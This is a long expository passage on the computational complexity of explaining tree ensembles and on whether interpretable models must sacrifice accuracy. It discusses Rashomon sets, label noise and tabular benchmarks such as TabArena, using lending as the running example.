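The last row of the table may surprise anyone who has used TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values for large boosted ensembles. Scott Lundberg and colleagues published the algorithm in 2018. The number of steps it takes grows with the product of the number of trees, the end points per tree and the square of the depth. For 100 trees with eight end points each and a depth of three, that product is only 7,200.

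The explanation is that TreeSHAP is normally used on the summed score. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts values of v, so if the output is a sum of trees, a feature's Shapley value is the sum of its Shapley values in the separate trees. One hard-looking problem becomes 100 easy ones. (TreeSHAP's original version averages over the missing features according to how many training cases took each branch, so its v differs somewhat from the one above, but it adds up in the same way.)

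The hardness result applies to the vote, because the trees' contributions no longer separate once the model compares the sum with a cut-off and outputs yes or no. Bassan and colleagues note the same contrast for linear models, where Shapley values are feasible for regression but may be intractable for classification. If a lender shows a refused applicant the Shapley values of the log-odds, the values are correct, but they divide up the score rather than the refusal. In the loan example, this difference was between 63% and half.

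Approximate answers for the refusal also take little computation. A program can draw a random order of the features and random values for the missing ones, then record how much revealing one feature changes the decision. The change is always −1, 0 or 1, so the average of 10,000 draws has a standard error of at most 0.01, which is precise enough for most purposes. Sampling is much less useful for checking sufficient reasons, because a single exception among a million cases makes a reason insufficient, and 10,000 draws would probably miss it.

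### Rewriting a forest as one tree

A lender could instead convert a forest into a single tree once and use that tree to answer all later questions. In 1996 Breiman and Nong Shang gave the name "born-again trees" to trees trained to imitate an ensemble. These surrogate models can disagree with the original. In 2020 Thibaut Vidal and Maximilian Schiffer published a method that finds the smallest tree that agrees with a forest on every possible input. It finds the smallest tree for each small region of the feature space, then combines these into trees for larger regions.

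In tests on forests of ten shallow trees, the single tree had fewer end points than the forest on some datasets and many times more on others. Removing branches that no training case reached can make the single tree smaller, but the pruned tree may disagree with the forest on new cases.

Some simple forests have no small equivalent tree. Suppose 21 trees each ask a different yes-or-no question, and the lender refuses anyone with 11 or more yeses. In a single equivalent tree, every path to a refusal must include at least 11 yeses. There are 352,716 ways to answer yes to exactly 11 of the 21 questions, and each needs its own end point because one path can't have two different sets of 11 as its yeses. Applicants with exactly ten yeses need another 352,716 end points, for approvals. The smallest exact tree therefore has at least 705,432 end points, even though anyone can follow the original vote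 by counting to 11. This makes the size of a born-again tree a poor measure of how readable the original forest was.

### Hard in theory, feasible in practice

Completeness results describe the worst cases, and a trained forest may be very different from two rules built to detect a sum. Researchers have also spent decades improving solvers, which are programs that search for solutions to logical or numerical constraints and can rule out many candidates at once. Bassan and colleagues list work that translates questions about tree ensembles into input for four kinds of solver. In one of these papers, Yacine Izza and João Marques-Silva (2021) proved that even computing a sufficient reason with no superfluous features is hard for a random forest. They also reported that their solver-based method handled forests of commonly used sizes.

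A computer can sometimes compute an explanation by brute force, evaluating the model on every possible input. A model with 20 yes–no features has about a million possible inputs, so a computer that evaluates 100,000 a second can finish in about ten seconds. It can then look up the answer to any of the questions in the table, even for a neural network, but the answer doesn't help a reader follow how the network works.

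An explanation can also be easy to compute but hard for a person to understand. For a linear classifier with 500 features, a program finds the shortest sufficient reason almost immediately, but that reason may list 300 features. Because Barceló and colleagues measure only how hard an explanation is to compute, their definition is a better guide to which post-hoc explanations someone could compute exactly than to transparency.

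### The assumptions and the 2026 refutation

All the gaps between single models and ensembles depend on unproved assumptions. If P and NP were equal, a computer could answer the first three questions in polynomial time for every model in the table. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog of the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, gives two reasons to believe that P and NP differ. Many people have looked for a fast method for NP-complete problems without success, and a fast method for any one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP. The author finds the second reason more compelling, though neither is a proof.

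The problem 3-SAT asks whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of clauses, each of which requires at least one of three conditions to hold. The ensemble of three-question trees above is another form of this problem. A stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) from 1999, stated that for some constant c above zero, every method for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps. OpenAI and Anthropic both released AI-generated refutations of ETH in October 2026. Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that OpenAI's method has an exponent of order n × log log n/√(log n), which eventually grows more slowly than cn for any c above zero. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a method that also counts the solutions.

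Neither method runs in polynomial time, so P versus NP remains open and the NP-complete and coNP-complete entries in the table still hold. The argument from two linear rules also holds, because the new method, as Fortnow notes, gives nothing new for subset sum, where the best known methods still take about 2^(n/2) steps. The refutation does weaken Bassan and colleagues' description of the gap between ensembles and their parts as exponential, because P ≠ NP only rules out polynomial methods, and an exponential gap needs a stronger assumption such as ETH. The practical difference is probably small, since with a million variables and base-2 logarithms, log log n/√(log n) is still about 0.97, before allowing for the unstated constant in front of it.

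ETH mattered more for the results on a fixed number of trees. With ten trees, doubling the number of end points in each multiplies the number of combinations by 2^10, or 1,024. With a fixed-parameter tractable (FPT) method, the number of trees would affect only a multiplier, not the power to which the input size is raised. If that power were two, doubling the input would only quadruple the time. Bassan and colleagues show that such methods exist if the number of end points per tree is bounded. In general, though, they prove that checking a sufficient reason for k trees is as hard as deciding whether a network contains k points that are all linked to one another. That problem, k-clique, is complete for the class W[1], so an FPT method for the trees would make FPT and W[1] equal.

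ETH had ruled this out, since it implied that nobody could find k-cliques much faster than by trying every group of k points. Without ETH, the W[1] results lose that support, but nobody has shown them to be wrong. Computational Complexity notes that a consequence of ETH can be true even if ETH is false. Rod Downey and Michael Fellows, who founded this branch of complexity theory, also gave an argument that doesn't use ETH. A program that can choose among n moves at each of k steps has n^k possible runs. If FPT equalled W[1], a computer could tell whether any of them succeeds in time where the exponent of n doesn't grow with k. They thought this about as implausible as P = NP.

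Researchers still use W[1]-hardness as evidence that a problem is difficult. In November, Siam (2026) proved in *Strong Backdoor to Forests is FPT* that one search problem on logical formulas is W[1]-hard. Siam also proved a separate bound on running time by showing that a faster method would yield a 3-SAT algorithm better than even the new ones from OpenAI and Anthropic.

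## The argument that accuracy costs transparency

Ensembles are hard to read and sometimes hard to explain, so a lender has a reason to use one only if it predicts better than a white-box model. Breiman thought it usually would. In a 2001 paper, he graded decision trees A+ for interpretability but B for prediction, and random forests A+ for prediction but F for interpretability. He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after Occam's razor, the principle that simpler explanations are better.

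### The Occam dilemma

Breiman argued mostly from examples, but the reasoning amounts to this:

1. The process that produces the outcomes is complex.
2. Only a complex model can capture a complex process.
3. People can't follow complex models.
4. Therefore, the most accurate model is not transparent.

Loan default depends on people's jobs, health and families, so it is hard to deny that the process is complex. People can't follow most large ensembles, although explainable boosting machines are an exception, and user studies would have to test how well people follow white-box models. Most of the dispute is about whether only complex models can capture a complex process. The argument's conclusion is about accuracy, so it follows only if every simple model predicts worse than the available data allow, not just if simple models fail to reproduce the whole process. If a lender knows nothing about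 applicants' health, neither a simple model nor a complex one can use that information.

Breiman's main evidence was a comparison of random forests with single CART trees on ten datasets. The forest made fewer errors on all ten. In recognising letters of the alphabet, the tree misclassified 12.4% of test cases and the forest 3.4%. On diabetes data the gap was much smaller, with error rates of 25.3% for the tree and 24.2% for the forest. One objection to all ten comparisons is that CART often misses the best small tree.

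Bruce Hoadley, the credit-scoring expert, offered a counterexample at the time. As Rudin recounts, all of Hoadley's models with 27 to 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and his large scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for data of this kind.

To handle this dilemma, Breiman advised choosing the most accurate model first and then trying to find out why it works, as he did when he shuffled features in the hepatitis data. This gives a post-hoc explanation but doesn't make the model itself more transparent.

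*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (2026) describes a conflict between interpretability and expressivity. One model is more expressive than another if it can approximate every function the other can, plus some the other can't. The paper defines highly complex models as uninterpretable, so the conflict follows almost automatically. But a more expressive model can also fit accidental patterns in the training data, so it isn't always more accurate on new cases.

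### What makes a trade-off real

In *Shaking up the dogma*, Grote and Buchholz give two conditions for a real trade-off. It must be impossible to satisfy both aims at once, and the choice between them must be hard because each option is better in some relevant way. They give the example of a government that wants to test a policy. A randomised trial provides the best evidence, but some participants get what seems to be the worse treatment. If another design provided equally good evidence without this drawback, there would be no trade-off.

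Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, applies the idea to sets of models. Accuracy and interpretability conflict when none of the accurate models is interpretable, and the size of the trade-off is how much accuracy someone loses by insisting on an interpretable model.

Grote and Buchholz know of no proof that accuracy and interpretability conflict in general. In fairness research, a theorem shows that two common statistical definitions of a fair risk score are incompatible. A similar theorem about interpretability would be hard even to state, because accuracy has an exact definition and interpretability doesn't.

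### Approximation error and estimation error

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, get around this problem by leaving interpretability undefined. They assume only that someone has judged which models in a class H are interpretable, and call this subset H_I. If R(h) is the probability that model h misclassifies a new case, then

lowest R(h) in H ≤ lowest R(h) in H_I

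because the best model in H_I also belongs to H. The best possible error of a white-box class therefore can't be lower than that of a larger class that contains it.

Complex model classes don't always contain the simple ones. For example, if losses rise in a straight line with the debt ratio, a linear regression can represent the line exactly, while a random forest can only approximate it with steps.

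The inequality is also about the best model in each class, and nobody knows which model that is. Training selects a model from a finite sample, and its error has two parts:

error = approximation error + estimation error

The approximation error is the lowest error that any model in the class could achieve, including unavoidable error because the outcome is partly random. The estimation error is the additional error from choosing a worse model because of chance patterns in the training sample. A larger class may have a lower approximation error, but it also gives training more chances to choose a worse model.

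Suppose the approximation error is 20% for a white-box class and 18% for a larger class. With 500 training cases, their estimation errors are 1 and 5 percentage points. If estimation error shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, the total errors are:

| Training cases | White-box class | Larger class |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 21.0% | 23.0% |
| 2,000 | 20.5% | 20.5% |
| 50,000 | 20.1% | 18.5% |

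The square root comes from a standard bound that Dziugaite and colleagues use for models chosen by minimising training error. The bound is roughly proportional to √(V/m), where m is the number of training cases and V is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases for which the class can produce every possible pattern of yes and no. Rules that refuse everyone above some number of late payments have V = 1, because they can't refuse an applicant with fewer late payments and accept one with more. Linear rules with n features have V = n + 1.

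Ensembles often do much better than such bounds suggest. A random forest, for example, averages its trees instead of searching for the one model with the lowest training error. On data from only 155 hepatitis patients, Breiman's forest was more accurate than his logistic regression, so a white-box model isn't always more accurate when the dataset is small.

### The reply from many good models

Rudin and the computer scientist Lesia Semenova have another reason to expect accurate white-box models to exist. They start from Breiman's own observation that many different models are often about equally accurate, which he called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. With 30 features, for example, there are about 140,000 possible linear regressions that use five of them, and many may have an error within 1% of the lowest. Breiman also trained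 a small neural network 100 times from random starting points and found 32 different solutions with about the same test error.

Breiman used the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the data about equally well, to criticize statisticians who inferred nature's mechanism from a single model. Rudin uses it to dispute the Occam dilemma, the claim that accuracy generally requires complex models. She argues that if there are many good models, some of them are probably simple.

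Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set of a class F as

R(F, θ) = all models f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f̂) + θ

Here L(f) is the error of f on the training data, f̂ is the model in F with the lowest training error, and θ is a tolerance. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) gives a 1–3% drop in accuracy as a typical tolerance. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in F that are in the Rashomon set.

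Suppose that a class F of complex models contains a simpler class, and that the distance between two models is how much their predictions differ. If the Rashomon set is large, it may contain a ball, meaning a good model together with every model in F within some distance δ of it. If every good complex model has a simple model within δ, then the ball contains a simple model. That model is in the Rashomon set, so it is nearly as accurate as the best complex one on the training data. If the set contains several separate balls, it contains at least that many simple models. A larger δ makes the assumption easier to satisfy, because the simple models can be cruder approximations.

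Semenova and colleagues also prove a guarantee that applies when some simple model's true error, meaning its error on all future cases, is within γ of the best complex model's. With 10,000 training cases, there is a 95% chance that the best simple model's training error is at most γ plus 1.2 percentage points above the best complex model's true error. But nobody can check whether the condition holds, because it depends on future cases.

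A large Rashomon set doesn't by itself guarantee that a simple model will be accurate. If 1% of 100,000 models are good, a random sample of 500 has about a 99.3% chance of including at least one of them. Semenova and colleagues use this kind of sampling as an illustration but admit that it is artificial, since simple models are not a random sample of complex ones. The simple models may all fail in the same way. For example, if the outcome is 1 when exactly one of two yes-or-no features is "yes", no GAM can classify all four combinations correctly, however many good models of other kinds exist.

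### How noise enlarges the set

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) propose in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are often large for data about people because of noise, meaning randomness in the outcome. For example, one of two borrowers with identical records may repay while the other defaults.

Noise in the outcomes directly narrows the gap in error between complex and simple models. If a model has error e and noise flips each outcome with probability ρ, its error becomes e + ρ(1 − 2e). With ρ = 0.2, a complex model's error rises from 10% to 26%, and a simple model's from 15% to 29%. The gap shrinks from five points to three, so the simple model joins the Rashomon set if the tolerance is three points.

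The paper also describes a longer path that depends on what the analyst does:

1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors. For the complex model above, the variance e(1 − e) rises from 0.09 to 0.19.
2. Higher variance makes training error a worse guide to the error on new cases.
3. An analyst who tests on held-out data notices this and switches to a simpler class, such as shallower trees.
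4. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is good, so an even simpler model may be good too.

For the link between variance and new cases, Semenova and colleagues prove that, with probability 1 − δ, a good model's true error exceeds its training error by at most

(2/3n) × log(G/δ) + √((2σ²/n) × log(G/δ))

where n is the number of training cases, G is the number of models whose true error is close to the best, and σ² is the largest variance among them. With 1,000 borrowers, 24 million good models and δ = 0.05, raising σ² from 0.09 to 0.19 raises this limit from about 7 percentage points to 10.

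The researchers acknowledge that experiments, rather than tight mathematical bounds, provide most of the support for a link between noise and large Rashomon sets. On four datasets, cross-validation selected shallower trees as they added noise. On 14 datasets, the share of good trees fell as the permitted depth rose from one to seven. When they flipped up to 25% of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees increased on average.

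Even if every step holds, the resulting models are simpler but may still not be simple. In the same paper, noise reduced the best number of trees in a boosted ensemble, but an ensemble that shrinks from 300 trees to 100 is still a black box. Noise explains why additional complexity stops improving accuracy, but the improvement may stop only after the model has become too complex for a person to read.

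### What the reply depends on

The reply depends on simple models being able to approximate complex ones. This is easy with one feature. If a risk curve rises steadily from 0 to 1, a staircase with five steps can stay within 0.1 of it everywhere. It gets harder with more features. Semenova and colleagues cite a bound for functions of d features in which the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where N is the number of flat pieces. At that rate, halving the error takes 2^d times as many pieces, or 1,024 times as many for ten features. The bound therefore guarantees little for a small tree unless only a few features matter. A GAM can use more features, but only if their effects are mostly additive.

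The source of the noise also matters. In the example with the 10% and 15% errors, suppose clerks had recorded some repayments as defaults and some defaults as repayments. The complex model would still classify 90% of the borrowers correctly, and the simple one 85%, so the three-point gap on the recorded outcomes would understate the real difference. Semenova and colleagues report estimates of 8% to 38.5% label noise in real datasets, and suspect that clerical errors are part of the cause. Breiman noted that "noise" also covers the effects of features nobody has measured. If a lender starts collecting bank-account records, some of the apparent randomness may disappear, and a more complex model may become worthwhile.

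Finally, a simple, accurate model may exist but be too hard to find. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the true rule predicts yes if every condition in at least one of three lists is met. One list might be "has paid late, rents, and has no savings". No fast program can always learn an accurate rule of this form unless RP = NP, which most experts think is false for much the same reasons as P = NP. A fast program can learn an accurate but longer formula, which it assembles from (2n)³ candidate conditions for n yes–no features. With 20 features there are 64,000 candidates, so the lender may end up with a formula far too long to read.

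The search is often manageable in practice. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* reports that GOSDT, a program for optimising trees, produces much sparser trees than the standard method but takes up to 100 times as long. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran GOSDT on loan data from FICO (formerly Fair, Isaac). It took 8.1 seconds to find a tree with seven end points whose accuracy, about 72%, roughly matched that of boosted trees.

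Before starting the search, an analyst can also run several kinds of algorithm. If they perform about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large, according to a rule of thumb from Semenova's work that *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes. The suggested algorithms include logistic regression, however, so an analyst who gets this result already has one fairly simple model that does well. The rule seems most useful for deciding whether to look for an even smaller one.

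### Noisy outcomes and near-certain labels

Rudin doesn't claim that simple models do well on every problem. Whether a borrower will default is partly random even given a full credit record, but whether a photograph shows a chair is not. Rudin thinks researchers who worked on these two kinds of problem reached opposite conclusions about complex models because each group generalised from its own data.

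Starting in 2007, Rudin's team tried to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using noisy data from dispatchers' notes and from records of underground cables that went back to the 1880s. Boosting and other complex methods did no better than logistic regression, which the power company's engineers could read. Their comments helped the team correct the data and refine the problem. Large neural networks do dominate in image recognition and language, where Rudin considers the labels nearly certain.

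Breiman's comparison of forests and trees partly fits this pattern. The forest eliminated 73% of the tree's errors on letters, whose labels are nearly certain, and only 4% on the diabetes data. But a high error rate doesn't prove that the outcome is random, so an analyst can't measure the noise from one model's errors. On 214 samples of glass, the tree misclassified 30.4% and the forest 22.0%, so more than a quarter of the tree's errors were avoidable.

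Statistical theory gives another reason why near-certain labels favour larger classes. Dziugaite and colleagues explain that when the best model in a class makes almost no errors, the bound on estimation error can shrink in proportion to C/m instead of √(C/m), where C measures the capacity of the class and m is the number of training cases. With 100,000 training cases, and leaving out constants, the bound is 0.01 for a large class with C = 1,000 that contains a nearly perfect model, and about 0.03 for a white-box class with C = 100 that doesn't. The white-box class loses its usual advantage in estimation error, and its approximation error is higher too.

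Near-certain labels don't always cause a trade-off. Rudin and colleagues mention MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images on which almost any method does well because the digits are easy to separate. They expect a trade-off when a complicated function determines the labels exactly. A common example is a surrogate model, which has to imitate a black box. The black box's outputs contain no noise, so the surrogate must reproduce all their detail. A seven-question tree might therefore imitate a lender's boosted trees badly, while another tree of the same size predicts actual defaults as well as the boosted trees do.

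The disadvantage of interpretable models is sometimes concentrated in a small share of cases. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) compares interpretable rules with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, in allocating kidneys from deceased donors. When both of the study's interpretable models certified a decision, the average cost was 4.8% higher than with XGBoost. When only one did, it was 20% or 28% higher, depending on which one. The kidneys in this second group made up 14.2% of the test set but accounted for about two-thirds of the additional cost. For the other kidneys, the case for a black box is much weaker than the overall average would suggest.

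### Evidence or values

Suppose a lender has searched thoroughly, and the best white-box model still misjudges 20% of applicants, while a black box misjudges 18%. Many philosophers think that only moral or social values can settle the choice between them. They rely on the argument from inductive risk, which holds that the evidence someone needs before accepting a claim depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. The white-box model may refuse more people who would have repaid, and the black box may make mistakes that nobody can detect and contest, so the lender has to decide which risk is more acceptable.

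Grote and Buchholz accept that values influence choices in machine learning, but they think evidence and good modelling can settle more of these choices than most philosophers assume. With meaningful features, a white-box model can sometimes match the black box's accuracy, which removes the conflict between accuracy and transparency. In other cases, one of the two is clearly more important for the task. Their example is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. Scientists can treat its predictions as hypotheses and test them by experiment, so for now accuracy matters more than understanding.

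The philosopher Alex John London (2019) also gives accuracy priority, in his case in medicine. Grote and Buchholz quote his view that the most powerful techniques gain accuracy by making the knowledge inside the machine less accessible. London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for decades without knowing how it worked, and thinks that careful testing matters more than an explanation. His argument is persuasive if patients mainly want to get better, but less so for someone who was refused a loan and wants to challenge the decision, because the model's accuracy on other people doesn't help them.

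Fazelpour observes that people don't usually want interpretability for its own sake. If they want it to catch mistakes, the model's accuracy alone may be the wrong thing to compare. Grote and Buchholz describe the possibility that an expert with an interpretable model will outperform a more accurate black box. If loan officers caught one in eight of the white box's errors and none of the black box's, without adding any of their own, the white box's error rate would fall from 20% to 17.5%, below the black box's 18%. Grote and Buchholz are cautious about this idea because they doubt that user studies support it well enough.

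How often loan officers catch errors is an empirical question. But the AlphaFold case may be easier than most, because accuracy and understanding are both scientific aims and benefit much the same people. When a lender uses an opaque model to gain two points of accuracy, the lender gets most of the benefit and refused applicants bear most of the harm. Measuring the gap doesn't settle whose interests should count for more.

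The same difficulty arises in the definition of the Rashomon set, because somebody has to choose the tolerance, θ. At three percentage points, the lender's white box counts as one of the good models and there is no trade-off, but at one point it falls outside the set. For a lender with 100,000 applicants, each percentage point of accuracy is 1,000 decisions.

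## Accuracy compared on tables of data

The accuracy gap between white-box and black-box models on real data depends a good deal on which models the researcher counts as white boxes. If only very small trees and formulas count, black boxes are more accurate on most datasets. If additive models with dozens of plots also count, the gap often nearly disappears, but a person has to read those plots to understand the model.

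*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) reports that the statistician David Hand showed more than 15 years earlier that simple models often had over 90% of the predictive power of much more complex ones. He used datasets from the public UCI repository. Suppose predictive power means the improvement over always predicting the more common outcome. If that guess is right 60% of the time and the best complex model is right 80% of the time, a simple model with 90% of the improvement is right 78% of the time. Hand did not claim this for every dataset, and later studies have found some where simple models do much worse.

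### A limit of seven elements

Sofie Goethals, David Martens and Theodoros Evgeniou (2022) counted a model as a white box only if it was a decision tree with at most seven end points, a rule list with at most seven rules, or a logistic regression with at most seven weights. They took the limit of seven from research on short-term memory, which Rudin also cites in favour of sparse models. Their black boxes were random forests, neural networks with one hidden layer, and support vector machines, which draw a curved boundary between the two outcomes. They also counted trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 elements as black boxes.

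The comparison used all 90 datasets with a yes–no outcome in the Penn Machine Learning Benchmark, a collection of real and simulated tables. Each model trained on 75% of the rows and predicted the outcomes for the rest. The main score was F1, which combines the share of "yes" predictions that are correct with the share of true "yes" cases that the model finds.

The best black-box model beat the best white-box model on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%) and tied or lost on the other 28. Most gaps were small, but a few were very large, and the white box was far ahead on a few datasets. The gap tended to be larger where a straight boundary couldn't separate the outcomes and smaller where much of the data was irrelevant, which fits the argument that noise favours simple models.

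Goethals and colleagues probably overestimated the black boxes' lead, because they picked the best model of each kind by its score on the test set and then compared those same scores. The highest of several noisy scores is usually too high, and the excess grows with the number of models. The study included up to six black boxes and three white boxes. If all nine models were equally good and their errors were independent, a black box would score highest two-thirds of the time by chance.

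The real effect must be smaller than that, because models trained on the same rows make similar mistakes, and the oversized trees, rule lists and regressions were included only when they had more than 50 elements. But the lead is more than luck, because the three main black-box methods ranked significantly above the three white-box methods across the datasets. The study may understate the accuracy of both kinds of model, since it left out boosted trees, which are black boxes that usually predict better than random forests on tables, and GAMs, which are white boxes.

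Goethals and colleagues also trained small surrogate models on the best black box's predictions, then used the surrogates to make predictions. On average, the surrogates did slightly better than white boxes trained on the true outcomes, perhaps because the black box had filtered out some of the noise. But part of the improvement may be luck, because the researchers again chose the winners on the test set, and the surrogates came from five methods while the ordinary white boxes came from three.

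Martens and Evgeniou later summarised the study for managers, with a co-author from the Boston Consulting Group. According to their INSEAD Knowledge article, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, a white box could be used without sacrificing accuracy on "almost 70 percent" of the datasets. That figure appears to be the study's 68.89%, which is the share of datasets on which the black box was *better*. If "without sacrificing accuracy" means that the white box did at least as well, the correct figure is 31%.

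The summary may instead count every dataset where the gap was below some small threshold. Most gaps were small, so that count could well be about 70%. But the summary gives no threshold, so readers can't check it. The study itself supports the more modest claim that black boxes were usually more accurate, and usually by a small margin.

### Additive models as competitors

A GAM with 30 features has 30 curves, so it would exceed the limit of seven, but many researchers count it as a white box because each curve can be read separately. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tried many settings for each model, for a total of 68,500 runs, and examined how readable the GAMs' plots were. They concluded that there is no strict trade-off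 between predictive performance and interpretability on tabular data.

If a strict trade-off means that the more accurate model is always less readable, a few datasets where a GAM matches the best black box are enough to refute it. But a lender still can't tell from that conclusion how many points a GAM would lose on the lender's own data. A GAM loses nothing on some datasets and a great deal on others, such as the bicycle rentals discussed below.

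*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* used far more data but tested no black boxes. It tested nine interpretable methods on 137 regression datasets, where the outcome is a quantity, and seven on 79 datasets with a yes–no outcome. Four methods were in both groups, so the total of 16 counts them twice. The datasets came from the same Penn collection that Goethals and colleagues used, without the simulated ones. Because the study has no black boxes for comparison, it can't measure how much accuracy is lost by using an interpretable method. If the best interpretable method explains 80% of the variation in an outcome, a black box might explain 81% or 95%.

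The study does measure how much white boxes differ in accuracy. They differed a lot in regression, where explainable boosting machines (EBMs) and symbolic regression, which searches for a formula made of simple mathematical operations, were the most accurate and linear models were near the bottom. With yes–no outcomes, EBMs were only slightly better, and most of the other methods overlapped in accuracy. A benchmark whose only white box is a linear model may therefore greatly overstate the gap between white and black boxes for quantities, such as the size of a loss, and overstate it less for yes–no outcomes, such as default.

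The study also tried to predict from a dataset's characteristics which method would do best. This worked for regression but not for yes–no outcomes, so a lender who wants to predict default will probably have to train several white boxes and compare them. Its definition of a white box was looser than the limit of seven, because it allowed trees six questions deep, which can have 64 end points.

### The TabArena standings

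Comparisons like these go out of date as new models appear. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) introduced *TabArena*, a benchmark that its maintainers keep updating. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Many of the rest were duplicates, started out as images or other kinds of data, or had no real prediction task behind them. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random combinations. They took the range of settings for EBMs from the model's developers, so the additive model had a fair chance.

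TabArena rates models with the Elo system from chess. A model rated D points higher than another is expected to win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)) of their comparisons, or about 91% for a 400-point lead. TabArena sets the rating of a random forest with default settings at 1,000. The ratings below come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, which copied the official leaderboard in June 2026 and lists the best version of each model. The last column applies the formula to those ratings.

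| Model | Type | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGluon 1.5 | Ensemble of many kinds of model | 1695 | 92% |
| TabPFN-3 | Tabular foundation model | 1673 | 91% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1513 | 80% |
| LightGBM | Boosted trees | 1433 | 72% |
| XGBoost | Boosted trees | 1375 | 64% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1171 | 36% |
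| Linear or logistic regression | Linear model | 962 | 14% |

The EBM is ahead of the random forest, which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction in 2001. A modern white box can therefore beat the black box on which he based the Occam dilemma. But black boxes have also improved, and the EBM now loses to boosted trees on most datasets and to the best foundation models on nearly all of them.

An Elo rating depends only on how often a model wins, so a model that always loses narrowly gets a very low rating. LennartPurucker's *New LBs*, a set of files from a somewhat earlier version of the leaderboard, also contains a measure called improvability, the percentage by which the best model's error on a dataset is lower than a given model's, averaged over the datasets. Improvability was 5.7% for AutoGluon, 11.6% for LightGBM, 15.3% for the EBM and 31.4% for linear models.

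Suppose the best model on a dataset has an AUC of 0.90, so its error, measured as the distance from a perfect score of 1, is 0.10. A model with the EBM's average improvability would have an error of 0.10/(1 − 0.153), or about 0.118, and so an AUC of 0.882. The same calculation gives 0.887 for LightGBM and 0.854 for a linear model. In this example, the EBM's AUC is almost three points higher than the linear model's and only half a point lower than that of LightGBM's boosted trees.

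These distances from the best model are somewhat too large for every entry. The leaderboard had about 50 entries, and the best one on each dataset was picked by its score on the test data, so its lead is partly luck. Even AutoGluon, which had the highest rating, was 5.7% away from the best entry, which varied by dataset.

The gap between white boxes and black boxes also varies with the kind of outcome. In the 2025 launch results, linear models had a rating of 998 on the 38 classification datasets, level with a default random forest, but only 489 on the 13 regression datasets. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found the same pattern. One likely reason is that TabArena scores yes–no predictions by AUC, which depends only on their order. A linear model can put borrowers in nearly the right order even if the true effect of debt is curved, but it will get the size of their losses wrong.

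### What ensembling adds, and what it does to the EBM

The board lists most models in three versions: with default settings, with the best settings found by tuning, and as a weighted average of several tuned models. In the earlier files, averaging raised the rating of RealMLP by 90 points, LightGBM by 50, the EBM by 39, linear models by 30 and CatBoost, another program for boosted trees, by 12. A gain of 90 points means the averaged version should beat the single one about 63% of the time. Erickson and colleagues report that CatBoost ranked first at the launch when each model had one set of tuned settings, but neural networks overtook it when every model could use averaging.

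TabArena averages the EBMs' predictions. For a yes–no outcome these are probabilities, so the result is generally no longer additive, a problem that Elo ratings don't show. Even the version with a single set of tuned settings averages eight EBMs, each trained on a different part of the data. A lender who wanted one readable set of curves would have to average the EBMs' log-odds instead or train a single EBM. Either could be a little less accurate than the rated model, but the lender can measure any loss before deciding.

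AutoGluon, which ranks first on the leaderboard, shows how much more accuracy a lender can gain by combining models if it doesn't need to read the combined model. When TabArena launched, an ensemble of all its models did even better. Erickson and colleagues think choosing between boosted trees and neural networks is a false dichotomy, because both improve such an ensemble. The ensemble could also include an EBM, but the EBM's curves would then account for only part of the prediction.

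### Foundation models and the limits of random splits

Tabular foundation models have changed the top of the leaderboard since 2025. Their developers train a neural network in advance on a very large number of other tables, many of them synthetic. To use one such model, TabPFN-3, a lender gives the network its past loans and their outcomes, along with a new application, and receives a prediction. The network's weights don't change, so there isn't even a formula fitted to the lender's data. To follow a prediction, someone would have to trace how the network processed the whole table of past loans.

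Newer foundation models have appeared since the June leaderboard. In October 2026, Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* compared 13 models on 19 datasets. LimiX-2 ranked first and a newer version of TabPFN ranked third. XGBoost came last, just behind logistic regression. On TabArena, XGBoost is more than 400 points ahead of linear models, so the lower ranks in Kalelioğlu's benchmark may reflect the settings more than the methods.

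TabArena's datasets all suit a random split between training and test rows. A lender has to predict how next year's borrowers will behave, which may be harder. *Beyond IID* (2026), by many of the same researchers, introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark that adds two other kinds of split. In one, all the test rows come later than the training rows. In the other, they belong to groups the model has never seen, such as a new hospital. Across 142 datasets, foundation models matched or beat the other models on datasets with up to 100,000 training rows. Tuned trees and ordinary neural networks still did better on larger datasets and on new groups.

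BeyondArena's 11 models include linear models but no additive ones, so it can't show whether an EBM becomes more or less accurate relative to boosted trees when conditions change. This matters to lenders because a flexible model may have learned patterns that don't last.

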